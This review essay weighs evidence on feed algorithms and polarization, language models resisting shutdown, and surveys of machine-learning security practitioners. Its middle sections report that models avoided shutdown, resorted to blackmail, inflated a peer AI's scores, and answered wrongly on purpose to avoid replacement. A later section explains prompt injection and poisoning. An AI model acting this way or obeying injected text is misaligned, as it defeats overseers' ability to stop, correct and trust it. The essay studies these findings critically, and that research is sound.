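Other researchers have used browser extensions to rearrange posts before users see them. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment of this kind with 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024. *Science* published the study the following year. After three days of normal use, the extension moved hostile political posts either down or up for a week. A language model classified a post as hostile if it showed at least four of eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity or support for political violence.

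Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.1 degrees warmer than the comparison group, and those who saw more ended 2.5 degrees colder. Both differences are only just distinguishable from zero, but they point in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

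In one of the study's exploratory results, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This suggests that immediate clicks would lead a ranker to promote political posts in general, but that some other factor would be needed for it to favor hostile ones.

The longest of these experiments, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people over six months around the 2024 election. Some promoted posts that appeal across party lines, and one added news from reliable sources. On average, the five rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 1.5 degrees. They had no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan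 violence, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

The fall in polarization is tiny. It is statistically significant at the 5% level, but the study had ten main outcomes, so this result alone would be weak evidence. It is more credible because Piccardi and colleagues found an effect in the same direction and of roughly the same size.

Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, as expected when someone alters a feed that engineers have tuned for engagement. Surprisingly, it rose by 0.32 minutes a day on X. If outsiders with a browser extension can increase the time people spend on X, its algorithm was not producing the most engaging feed available, let alone following the best long-term strategy for reshaping its users. However, the measurements cover only desktop computers, and X may not train its algorithm to increase time spent.

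### Brief reactions and slow effects

Some effects of a feed fade quickly. Participants in the Piccardi experiment felt less angry and sad while scrolling through a feed with fewer hostile posts, but a survey after the experiment found no difference. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Twitter users thought worse of their political opponents just after reading posts the engagement algorithm had picked, and the researchers say it is unclear whether this lasts. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* found that slanted YouTube recommendations had limited effects on attitudes, but the exposure was short.

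These experiments, like companies' A/B tests, can miss effects on a whole society. For example, a ranking that rewards outrage could lead politicians and journalists to write angrier posts, which would reach the comparison group too. For this reason, *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues for combining experiments with observational evidence, as climate scientists and epidemiologists do. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the missing effects are large.

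### Which claims survived

A platform's own algorithm can move political opinions within weeks, as the worried side expected. But as far as anyone has measured, switching the algorithm off doesn't undo the change, and ranking by engagement doesn't make people hate the other party much more, although that side expected both. The measured effect on X was a shift to the right on particular issues, not the drift to both extremes that Russell described.

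Experiments contradict the reassuring claim that algorithms have no political effect. They support only the narrower claim that taking people off Facebook's or Instagram's algorithmic feed for three months in late 2020 did not detectably change their attitudes. The assumption that a less divisive feed must lose users was also wrong on X, though it held on Facebook.

Nobody has yet shown selection in a real feed. The simulations make it a reasonable worry for any recommender that plans ahead, or that a company chooses by long-term retention, and they give engineers something specific to look for. Zach Groff's doubt that existing systems were already doing what Russell described still looks justified. The test that could settle the question requires a company's launch records and showing two groups of users the same feed for a few weeks.

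## A developer's re-test of shutdown resistance

Outsiders can't run the test that would settle Russell's claim about feeds, but a claim about AI agents was checked sooner. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, reported that some language models, including Google DeepMind's Gemini, avoided shutdown so that they could finish a task. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies why models behave as they do, rebuilt the experiment to look for the cause.

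### Why resistance to shutdown would matter

The worry that AI systems will resist shutdown comes from instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals give reasons for the same intermediate steps. For example, neither a system that proves theorems nor one that sells shoes can get anything done after somebody switches it off. Thorstad (2026) sets out the argument, which goes back to Nick Bostrom and others, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Staying on would help an agent achieve most goals in most situations, so agents with those goals will probably try to stay on, and will therefore probably avoid shutdown. This matters because turning the system off is the obvious answer to most fears about a dangerous AI.

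Some mathematical results suggest that an AI agent may have reason to resist shutdown. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Alexander Turner and others that where shutdown cuts off every other outcome, most possible reward functions favour avoiding it. Russell and others proved that an agent certain of its objective has reason to disable its off switch unless the human in charge is perfectly rational. Thorstad's main objection is that an agent can have several goals, including doing what people ask. Staying on may help with one goal and conflict with another, so the argument needs a further premise about how much weight the agent gives each goal.

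A toy calculation helps to separate the possible causes of resistance. Suppose an agent has four maths problems left and gives each a weight of 1. It also gives a weight of *w* to obeying a shutdown order and *s* to staying on for its own sake. In the middle of the task, it resists if 4 + *s* is greater than *w*. After the task, it resists only if *s* is greater than *w*. Instrumental convergence concerns the 4, because any unfinished task gives the agent a reason to stay on, while a survival drive would be represented by *s*. Language models don't literally do this sum, but an experimenter can try to change each part of it separately.

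### Palisade's experiment

Palisade's researchers gave models a series of maths problems to fetch one at a time. Partway through, the model received a warning that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine it was running on. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad reports that in the fullest version of the study, which covered thirteen models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95% of runs. When the user's message included an instruction to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

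Thorstad finds the high rates unsurprising, because the models had a task and no reason to think shutdown would do anything but interrupt it. In the toy calculation, they had little reason to set *w* high, so they would have resisted whether *s* was large or zero. High rates in that version are therefore very weak evidence of a survival drive.

### What Google DeepMind changed

Palisade's earlier report had covered o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which resisted less often than o3. The DeepMind team reconstructed the setup from transcripts Palisade had released. Rohin Shah, who had questioned the arguments against recommender systems, suggested the investigation.

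The team ran each version 1,000 times on Gemini 2.5 Pro. With no advance instruction about shutdown, Gemini complied in 7% of runs. Compliance rose to 84% when the team told Gemini beforehand that it might get a shutdown message and must comply, and to 100% when the team added that this instruction took priority over all others.

The 7% non-compliance rate looks worse than it is because the team counted any response other than immediately asking for the next problem, including trying to save work or hand in answers early. Palisade counted only successful avoidance of shutdown.

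The team also read Gemini's reasoning. In the version with the advance warning, whenever Gemini failed to comply, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or at least keep its progress. In 89% of these runs, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. One researcher compared this to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game, and the player has to decide whether the announcement is part of the puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro sorted its own reasoning to produce these figures, though people checked a sample.

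The wording that reached 100% ranked the instructions by priority. It also told Gemini to keep asking for the next problem, because in some runs Gemini had done nothing, apparently treating inaction as the way to accept shutdown. So the last rise, from 84% to 100%, may be due to clearer directions as well as clearer priorities.

The team ran two more tests to look more directly for a survival drive. In one, they kept the clarified instructions but told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. In the other, they went back to the unclarified instructions but asked for shutdown only after Gemini had handed in its answers, when it had no work left to finish. Gemini complied in every run of both tests. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each test, and in all 500 with the clarified instructions alone.

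In the toy calculation, compliance after the task means that *s* was smaller than the *w* of an ordinary order. *s* could still have been above zero, and the team allowed that the models might have a mild preference for staying on. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million sessions. The team expected that resistance might return in a modified set-up or a larger sample, and did not offer its wording as a general remedy. It concluded that Palisade's environment is too sensitive to instructions to provide much evidence about self-preservation. It thought the results pointed more to accidents caused by unclear instructions, which it considered a legitimate concern, than to models with an agenda of their own.

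Google DeepMind was testing its own product, and the result was convenient for it. This warrants some skepticism, but less than a company's reassurance about its own model usually does, because others can repeat the experiment and Palisade's own figures for o3 and GPT-5 are similar. The team also found full compliance in a rival's models, which it had no obvious reason to want. A bigger limitation is that it did not test Grok 4, the model that later resisted shutdown most in Palisade's tests.

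### The exchange beneath the post

One commenter thought the team had missed what made the experiment interesting. Smarter systems will notice that many things people don't want, such as avoiding shutdown, would help them achieve their goals. Today's models also give explicit instructions a lot of weight, so a developer can probably suppress each such behaviour by naming it. In the commenter's view, this shows only that the instruction outweighed the model's instrumental reasoning, which may be unchanged.

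One of the researchers replied by separating narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, the model avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt a task the user gave it. In the general kind, training has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. The researcher thought the narrow kind explained all of Palisade's results and no longer counted them as evidence for the general kind, which might still exist.

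The two hardly disagreed about the evidence. The commenter had already expected instrumental reasoning, because any system that performs well on long tasks needs it, and considered Palisade's results merely consistent with that. The researcher agreed that the expectation was reasonable but pointed out that it had no bearing on whether the experiment added anything. The researcher was asking about *s*, for which the likelihood ratio is close to 1, while the commenter was already sure about the 4.

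Their main disagreement was about the threat model. The commenter argued that a system that concluded anew in each session that staying on was useful would be about as dangerous as one with a lasting goal. The researcher called this a crux. In the researcher's view, a model that takes its goal from the prompt is "a powerful and dangerous tool", but people can also use the prompt to state constraints that outrank the goal, and more capable models should understand those constraints better. A model whose goals persist across contexts might ignore them.

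The commenter and the researcher mostly disagreed about the extrapolation premise. The commenter expects the pull of the task to grow if a later system has 4,000 steps left instead of four maths problems, especially with more training on long tasks. The researcher expects people to be able to keep *w* above that pull.

Another participant asked whether a general statement, such as telling the model that its real goal is to obey the user's intent, would have removed the resistance. The researcher said no, because the model didn't know what the user intended in such a strange situation. That answer weakens the researcher's case, because a constraint the researcher had proposed earlier, never to do anything a fully informed creator would disapprove of, depends on the same kind of guess. Operators can write a specific exception only for a situation they have foreseen. So although the researcher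 seems right about what the experiment showed, the commenter also seems right that success with one specific instruction is little evidence of how a model will behave in a case nobody thought of.

Another suggestion was to test models whose drive comes from training instead of a prompt. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes such a test, in which researchers trained models on answers that treat the model's continued operation as worth preserving, then gave them 36 new scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar events. The version trained on answers that gave the model a personal stake showed the strongest self-preservation. Developers can therefore deliberately train in a tendency that carries over to new situations, but this test doesn't show whether ordinary training does so by accident.

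### Stricter instructions

Palisade also tried clearer wording. According to Thorstad, Grok 4 still resisted shutdown 67% of the time when told explicitly that it must allow shutdown even if the task was unfinished. Resistance fell to 2% when the prompt added that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". The DeepMind team tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment and found them less effective than its own wording.

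Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports an apparently contradictory result, that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under the strict instruction. The discrepancy is probably due to where Palisade put the instruction. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports that most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than in the user's message. Ambiguity alone doesn't easily explain this, because the system prompt is supposed to outrank the user, so moving the instruction there should have made the priority clearer.

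Palisade considered ambiguity and survival behaviour and decided that they couldn't be the whole explanation. It thought the most likely cause was that reinforcement learning had taught some models to put finishing tasks ahead of following instructions carefully. This is close to DeepMind's account, which also traces the behaviour to the task. Live Science nevertheless introduced the study with the idea that models might be developing a "survival drive", an explanation that neither group favoured.

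A later experiment supports Palisade's guess. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), 40 agents running on two OpenAI models received a signal to halt in the middle of a routine check, and none stopped. Even agents that noticed the signal tended to finish the remaining commands and mention it afterwards, sometimes with an apology. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash noticed the signal and stopped.

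### Scenarios without a task to finish

A reader of DeepMind's post raised a harder case from experiments that Anthropic published in 2025. In these, a model working for a fictional company learned from emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Most of the models Anthropic tested sometimes resorted to blackmail even when they had no assigned goal and the replacement would pursue the same aims, so an unfinished task can't explain the behavior. Anthropic could not tell how much of it came from a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, or suspicion of the set-up, but suspected a combination.

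A model that suspects a scenario is artificial may behave worse or better as a result. The DeepMind team thought Gemini resisted shutdown in Palisade's task partly because it took the shutdown message for a puzzle. Zhang and colleagues recount that in Anthropic's scenario, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 55.1% of runs where it described the events as real, but in 6.5% of runs where it called them a test. If that difference reflects what the model believed, a test that looks artificial could underestimate how often a model would misbehave in real use.

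Results on these scenarios have improved. When outside researchers ran Anthropic's code on five newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 never misbehaved. Warnings did little to reduce misbehavior in the other three. An explicit ranking of goals helped more when it was more specific, which fits the commenter's suspicion about general instructions. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, along with new kinds of failure in other simulations. The researchers warn that their rates don't estimate how often models fail in real use, because they searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models.

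### Test prompts and real prompts

A team inside a large AI company can also know what instructions businesses give their agents. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that Google DeepMind published research in March 2026 tracing much of the earlier scheming against shutdown to prompts that stressed how important it was to achieve the goal. The risk fell to almost nothing without that emphasis, and the researchers noted that businesses almost never use such language.

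This inside knowledge is useful, but "almost nothing" still needs to be quantified. Suppose, with invented figures, that goal-stressing language appears in 1 prompt in 1,000 and produces resistance 20% of the time, while all other prompts produce it 0.1% of the time. In a million sessions, the rare prompts would account for 200 cases and the ordinary ones for about 1,000. Most of the resistance would then come from prompts that look safe in a test of a few hundred runs.

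Other experiments partly support DeepMind's account. *SchemeArena* (2026) found that an explicit long-term goal in the prompt was the main trigger for scheming and that added pressure made little further difference. Some scheming occurred without either the goal or the pressure. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models realistic office and computing tasks, each with an approved method and a tempting shortcut. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs, and two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of the cases. Blocking the approved method raised the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37, while describing the task as critical made no difference.

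In that study, when the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it 7.6 percentage points more often if it was useful for the task than if it was useless. This is decent evidence that models do such things partly because they help with the task, as the commenter beneath DeepMind's post assumed. The behavior requires only an obstacle, not a dramatic prompt, and obstacles are common in real workplaces.

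*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) came closer to real conditions by inserting requests to stop into 50 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. The agents could check whether a request came from a trusted operator. Across seven models, 1.4% of responses failed to comply. Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.6, complied every time in 3,000 tests each. Grok 4.6 is a successor to the model that had resisted Palisade's instructions. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of non-compliance, 6.1%. About a quarter of the non-compliant responses said that the task came first. In nearly a fifth, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing, which looks more like a mistake than resistance.

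Biyani and colleagues found that, on a set of benchmark tasks, Anthropic's Fable 5 never refused a request to stop that it could verify, but failed to comply with 23% of those it couldn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely refused genuine requests, but it also obeyed 26 of 32 fake ones that the researchers had planted in files. An agent that obeys every message telling it to stop is easy to sabotage, so a test that gives the agent no way to verify the request will count some reasonable caution as resistance.

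### Models that protect other models

Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, claim that models also act on goals that nobody gave them. The team, from Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz, asked each of eight models to evaluate another AI or manage the files that contained it, when doing the job faithfully would lead to that AI's shutdown. All eight sometimes protected the other AI, for example by inflating its scores or preventing its shutdown. Gemini 3 Flash prevented the shutdown in 99.7% of trials with a peer it had previously worked well with. Gemini 3 Pro also acted against its own shutdown more often when a peer was present (31% of trials) than when none was (1%).

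Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that the prompts contained no language stressing the importance of the task. That answers DeepMind's specific explanation, but a test can nudge a model in other ways. The replication *Peer preservation in LLMs* reports that the models read documents about their past work with the peer, summed up in a trust score that was 9.5 out of 10 for the best relationship. Few businesses would give an agent a file like that just before asking it to grade that peer.

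The replication found effects in the same direction as the original in most scenarios, but their sizes varied. Its figures for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team also got different results when it ran that model again. When the replication replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job, the models protected the human about as much. This makes loyalty among AIs an unlikely explanation. An overextended reluctance to cause harm, one of the possibilities Potter and colleagues list, fits better.

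If so, the model was protecting neither its task (the 4 in the toy calculation) nor itself (the *s*). The behaviour is still a problem for the idea that a model's goals come from its prompt, because this goal appears to have come from training. An operator who didn't know about it would have no reason to write an instruction against it.

### Looking for self-preservation in current models

After DeepMind's criticism, researchers needed a test in which an unfinished task couldn't explain the result. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, 2026) had each model play two roles with the same performance figures: an existing system and a slightly better one that might replace it. A model showed bias if it recommended keeping the existing system in the first role but replacing it in the second. Thirteen of the 23 models did this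 in more than 40% of scenarios, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 3.5%.

This test removes the unfinished task but introduces role-play. A lawyer who argues well for any client would score 100% on it without having a stake in the outcome. Several models showed less bias when they reasoned more, which suggests that some of the bias was careless advocacy. The test is better evidence that companies shouldn't ask a model whether to replace it than that models want to survive.

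Zhang and colleagues come closer to separating the causes. In November 2026 they reported on 15 models in 142 scenarios, each of which gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown or report its own fault. Agents showed some self-preservation in 26.4% of runs, and in 70% of those runs the user didn't get the outcome they needed. The scenarios deliberately put agents under a lot of pressure, and the definition of self-preservation is broad. It includes handing a delegated decision back to the user, which accounts for 43% of Claude Haiku 5.5's cases and may often be sensible.

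The comparisons between scenarios are more informative than the overall rate. When the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion, cases in which it cited its own fate fell from 10% of runs to 3%, while cases in which it cited the task stayed at 12%. Giving the agent less freedom, or making the work less likely to fail without it, reduced the cases in which it cited the task but not those in which it cited its own fate. In another test, agents deliberately answered questions wrongly in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when it would not. But agents asked to delete themselves resisted in only 10% of runs, rising to 54% when their memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes.

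So both parts of the toy calculation seem to operate in some current models, and the DeepMind researcher's narrow explanation is adequate for Palisade's experiment but doesn't explain all the later results. However, Zhang and colleagues could read the reasoning of three models, and two of them described almost every scenario as a test. Those two showed self-preservation anyway, but nobody knows whether they would do the same in ordinary work.

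Google's models had both the lowest and the highest rates in the study, 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also one of the models that complied with every stop request in the recorded developer sessions. The two studies measure different things, since obeying a direct order is easier than volunteering for deletion. Still, quoting only one study's rate could make the model look harmless or alarming. DeepMind's 2025 results for Gemini 2.5 Pro would not have predicted either number.

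## Surveys of practitioners and AI researchers

Checking a claim about a whole industry, such as that attackers could easily corrupt companies' AI systems, requires information from many companies, because a company that re-tests its own model learns only about that model. Researchers usually collect this information with a survey. They then have to rely on what respondents say about their own systems, and how reliable those answers are depends a good deal on the question.

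### Who can reach what

For years, security researchers published attacks on machine learning without knowing how many companies were vulnerable to them. Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners to find out. They worked out what an attacker needs for each of the six most studied attacks, then asked whether third parties could access the training data, the model's parameters, or the running system's inputs or outputs, and how many queries an outsider could send. The researchers compared the answers with each attack's requirements themselves, so respondents didn't need to have heard of any attack or to feel threatened by one.

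| Attack | What the attacker does | Systems open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Alters training data to make the model perform worse | 6.6% |
| Backdoor | Plants a pattern in training data that later triggers a chosen output | 4.7% |
| Evasion | Alters an input so that the finished model gets it wrong | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Copies a model by sending queries and recording the answers | 35.3% |
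| Membership inference | Works out whether a particular record was in the training data | 37.3% |
| Attribute inference | Works out a sensitive property of the training data from the model's parameters | 4.8% |

So all six attacks are possible in practice, but three of them are possible on only roughly one system in twenty. The true shares may be somewhat higher, because a quarter of respondents skipped at least one of the main access questions but still count in the total. For example, respondents who let outsiders send queries and see the results but kept everything else closed make up 33% of all respondents and 44% of those who answered all four questions.

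Poisoning is the clearest example of the complaint that research assumes attackers can do too much. In 13 of 16 published poisoning papers, the attacker altered 10 to 30% of the training data, and in the other three, more. Fewer than 11% of respondents took that proportion of their data from public sources, where an outsider might tamper with it. About 30% took none of their data from public sources, and another 20% took less than a tenth.

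Of 11 papers on evasion without access to the model's parameters, eight used attacks that needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. Most of those who answered allowed no queries, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system with no limit, so a better measure is how many systems an attack can reach. By the researchers' count, an attack that needs 100 queries could reach about 29% of systems, and one that needs only a handful could reach up to 44%. The criticism of the academic assumptions is fair, but they still hold for many systems.

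An attacker can compromise a model without access to the company's stored training data. About 72% of respondents said that outsiders could not reach their training data, but roughly 17% of that group had taken more than half of the data from public sources, so an attacker could have tampered with it before the company collected it. Nearly half of all respondents also fine-tuned models trained by someone else, which might already contain a backdoor.

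### What practitioners worry about

A year earlier, several of the same researchers had surveyed 139 practitioners about attacks for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022). Twenty-four of them (17%) said somebody had circumvented their AI systems. When asked what happened, only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Six described data breaches, four described ordinary intrusions such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency, and nine gave too little detail to classify.

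In two of the five cases, self-driving cars misread images, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The most detailed case was a kind of poisoning, but the people responsible were unlike the attackers considered in most poisoning papers. They were employees of a partner company who labeled training data, felt threatened by automation, and either stalled the work or sabotaged it.

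Before naming any attack, the researchers asked respondents for the most pressing security problem in their daily work. Respondents mentioned problems with data, such as leaks, 52 times, ordinary security problems 35 times, and attacks on machine learning 21 times. The researchers then described several attacks and asked how relevant each was, and respondents feared poisoning most.

This result fits poorly with the 2023 figures, in which outsiders could directly poison 6.6% of systems but could attempt evasion, model stealing or membership inference on more than a third. The two surveys had different respondents, and it is reasonable to worry more about an attack that does more damage. Even so, the worry ratings would have been a poor guide to where companies are exposed.

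The reasons people gave were more useful than their ratings. Of those who dismissed poisoning, 14 said that no outsider could reach the data, which was something they were reporting about their own systems. Eight doubted that anyone would bother, but they were guessing about the motives of potential attackers.

The 2022 survey also allows a rough test of MacKenzie's certainty trough. If the trough applied here, product owners and auditors would have worried less about the attacks than the engineers who build the models. Grosse and colleagues found no difference in concern between technical and non-technical staff for any of the attacks, though they divided the sample crudely and could have missed a small difference.

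### Drawing the system

For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 people at European start-ups. Each participant sketched a machine-learning project and marked where an attacker might strike.

Many participants confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary computer security. One, asked about backdoors in a neural network, pointed to the ready-made Python modules the project relied on, which might contain conventional software backdoors. Academics would consider this a confusion, though a malicious module could do just as much harm as a backdoored network, and 89% of respondents in the 2023 survey built their models partly with open-source code.

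Participants also tended to draw whole workflows. Six of the 15 described several models or several chains of processing, and five drew the model as one part of a larger product, while most academic papers study a single model. Some security researchers have since adopted the wider view. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organizations, argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security in the system around it. The start-up staff had the more realistic picture, though probably because they drew what they had built and not because they had thought harder about attackers.

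The practitioners were less reliable judges of attackers' motives. Seven of the 15 doubted that anyone would want to attack their systems or be able to. A participant in healthcare couldn't see what anyone would gain by fooling the company's model. Yet a participant in cybersecurity had seen many ordinary criminals exploit gaps in AI systems for semi-automated fraud, probably without knowing that researchers had a name for such attacks.

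Practitioners may also understate their defences. Three participants had people checking a model's work but didn't think of this as protection against attackers. A questionnaire about defences would have missed those checks unless it included a question about who looks at the model's output.

### Who and what the surveys missed

All three studies relied on volunteers. Nine people declined to join the 2022 study after seeing the questionnaire, because they felt they knew too little or thought the topic irrelevant to them. Two multinational companies refused the interviews after internal risk assessments. The least informed practitioners and the most guarded companies are therefore probably under-represented. Grosse and colleagues give a margin of error of about 6% for the 2023 survey, but that figure assumes a random sample, and they recruited through social media, personal contacts and online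 communities.

Respondents can only report attacks they noticed, and some attacks are hard to notice. Someone copying a model, for example, sends queries that may look just like a customer's. If victims notice one attack in five, the 3.6% of respondents who described a real attack in 2022 would imply a true rate of 18%, and if they notice one in two, about 7%. Grosse and colleagues tried to estimate the detection rate in 2023 by asking respondents how likely they were to notice an attack, but the answers were too uninformative to use.

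The 2023 survey excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. This made sense for a questionnaire about training data, since those people have none. But the exclusion has left the survey badly out of date, because building on another company's model is now a normal way to make an AI product.

### Language models and agents

Prompt injection, the best-known attack on language models, was not among the six. An attacker puts instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page or a retrieved document, and the model follows them. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software security risks, ranked it first for language-model applications in 2023. It was still first in 2025, according to *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026), and in the 2026 list cited in *SoK* (2026).

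Prompt injection only requires an agent to read something the attacker wrote. The attacker needs no access to training data or parameters and may never query the model. A new version of the 2023 questionnaire would therefore need questions about whose text the agent reads and what the agent can do afterwards.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a survey of this question, but it covers only what practitioners know about deployed systems. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and on 306 survey responses from people who build agents, of which it kept the 86 about systems in production or pilot use. Of the surveyed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. About half served mainly the company's own employees, but 69% retrieved confidential data. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed the agent's sequence of tasks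 in advance, and the only team that let its agent explore freely did so in a sandbox cut off from real systems.

The teams told Pan and colleagues that they put quality ahead of security. For security, they relied mostly on limiting what an agent could do, for example by letting it read records but not change them. This protects the records from damage, but the agent can still reveal confidential data if its answer reaches the wrong person.

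These facts count against arguments that assume companies were already letting agents run unsupervised in 2025. But agents have improved a great deal since the study ended that November, so the step counts are probably out of date. Pan and colleagues offer the numbers as evidence of how teams approach the problem, not as lasting estimates. They studied only teams whose agents were still running, so a team that had switched its agent off after an accident would not be among the 86.

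Fourteen of the 20 interviewed teams used off-the-shelf models without further training. Grosse and colleagues' questions about who could access the training data would have had little relevance to them. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of staff who monitor networks for intrusions, adapted more directly by admitting only people with experience of language models, nearly the reverse of the 2023 rule.

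Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers who had worked on the risks of their own agents. A cybersecurity team had caught one developer's agent trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains everything else on the machine. Another developer, whose agent handled bank transactions, wanted to protect "every step" from prompt injection. Fourteen of the 35 mentioned the risk that an agent would leak company secrets or personal information.

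The developers had less to say about harms further from the product, such as job losses. They mostly ranked risks by their effect on the agent's performance, customers or the business. One had put off dealing with the risk that the agent might exploit users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now". Fifteen described risks as partly outside their control or responsibility, often because another team had built the relevant component. Lee and colleagues studied a single company, and each count covers only what came up in an hour's conversation, so the counts can't be used as rates for the industry.

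These priorities are not new. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports interviews at 28 organizations, where most practitioners lacked the tools to protect their models or respond to attacks. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites a study of 72 people that attributed low awareness of these threats to companies putting functionality first. Practitioners have since become more familiar with some attacks, but they still seem quickest to notice risks that threaten the product.

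### What AI experts know about alignment

Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about more distant dangers. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) is based on 111 responses to a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the fellowship that funded the survey.

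Respondents rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. They then rated how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". After reading a short passage, they rated the statements again.

Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, well or fairly well. Only 8% knew coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed, that well. The survey's abstract says that 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, which understates familiarity because other respondents knew it a little or had heard the name. Still, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name.

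People can also know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, which means choosing the model with the lowest average error on the training data, though many of them must have done it in their work. Similarly, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, but 63% barely knew the term "instrumental convergence". At least 14% of respondents must therefore have accepted something close to its conclusion while barely knowing the term.

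### Does unfamiliarity cause doubt?

Respondents who knew less about AI safety tended to worry less. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that doubt about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

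The link is weak, however. The correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so knowing the term accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. A few safety researchers may also account for much of the link. Their average scores are all consistent with a group of just seven people. If there were seven, none of them agreed with the off-switch statement, because their average of 1.29 out of 5 is too low for even one to have agreed. If all seven also knew the term "scalable oversight", about 21% of the other people who knew it agreed with the statement, compared with 41% of those who didn't. That leaves only about 19 people in the first group, so a gap of that size could be chance.

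Concern about AI could also come first and lead people to read the literature. This is presumably clearest for the safety researchers, since few people take such a job without some concern about the subject. Both concern and reading could also depend on when people expect human-level AI to arrive. Someone who thinks it is a century away has little reason to worry or read about it, and the safety researchers disagreed much more strongly than the academics with the claim that such AI is too far off to matter.

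The reading exercise was the best chance to separate these explanations, because a computer randomly assigned people one of four passages. Three passages warned about powerful technology, and the fourth, used for comparison, was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. If people doubted the risk mainly because they didn't know the arguments, the three warnings should have raised concern more than the news article did. Concern rose slightly overall, but the passages had similar effects, and Field could not establish that any of them had made a difference. This is only weak evidence against the idea that unfamiliarity causes doubt, because people read for just a few minutes and only 87 completed that stage, about 22 per passage.

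The 2022 security survey had the same problem. The 40 respondents who said they knew about attacks on machine learning were more worried about them than the other 99, but were no more likely to have encountered one. Grosse and colleagues call this a chicken-and-egg problem, since knowledge may cause concern and concern may lead people to seek knowledge.

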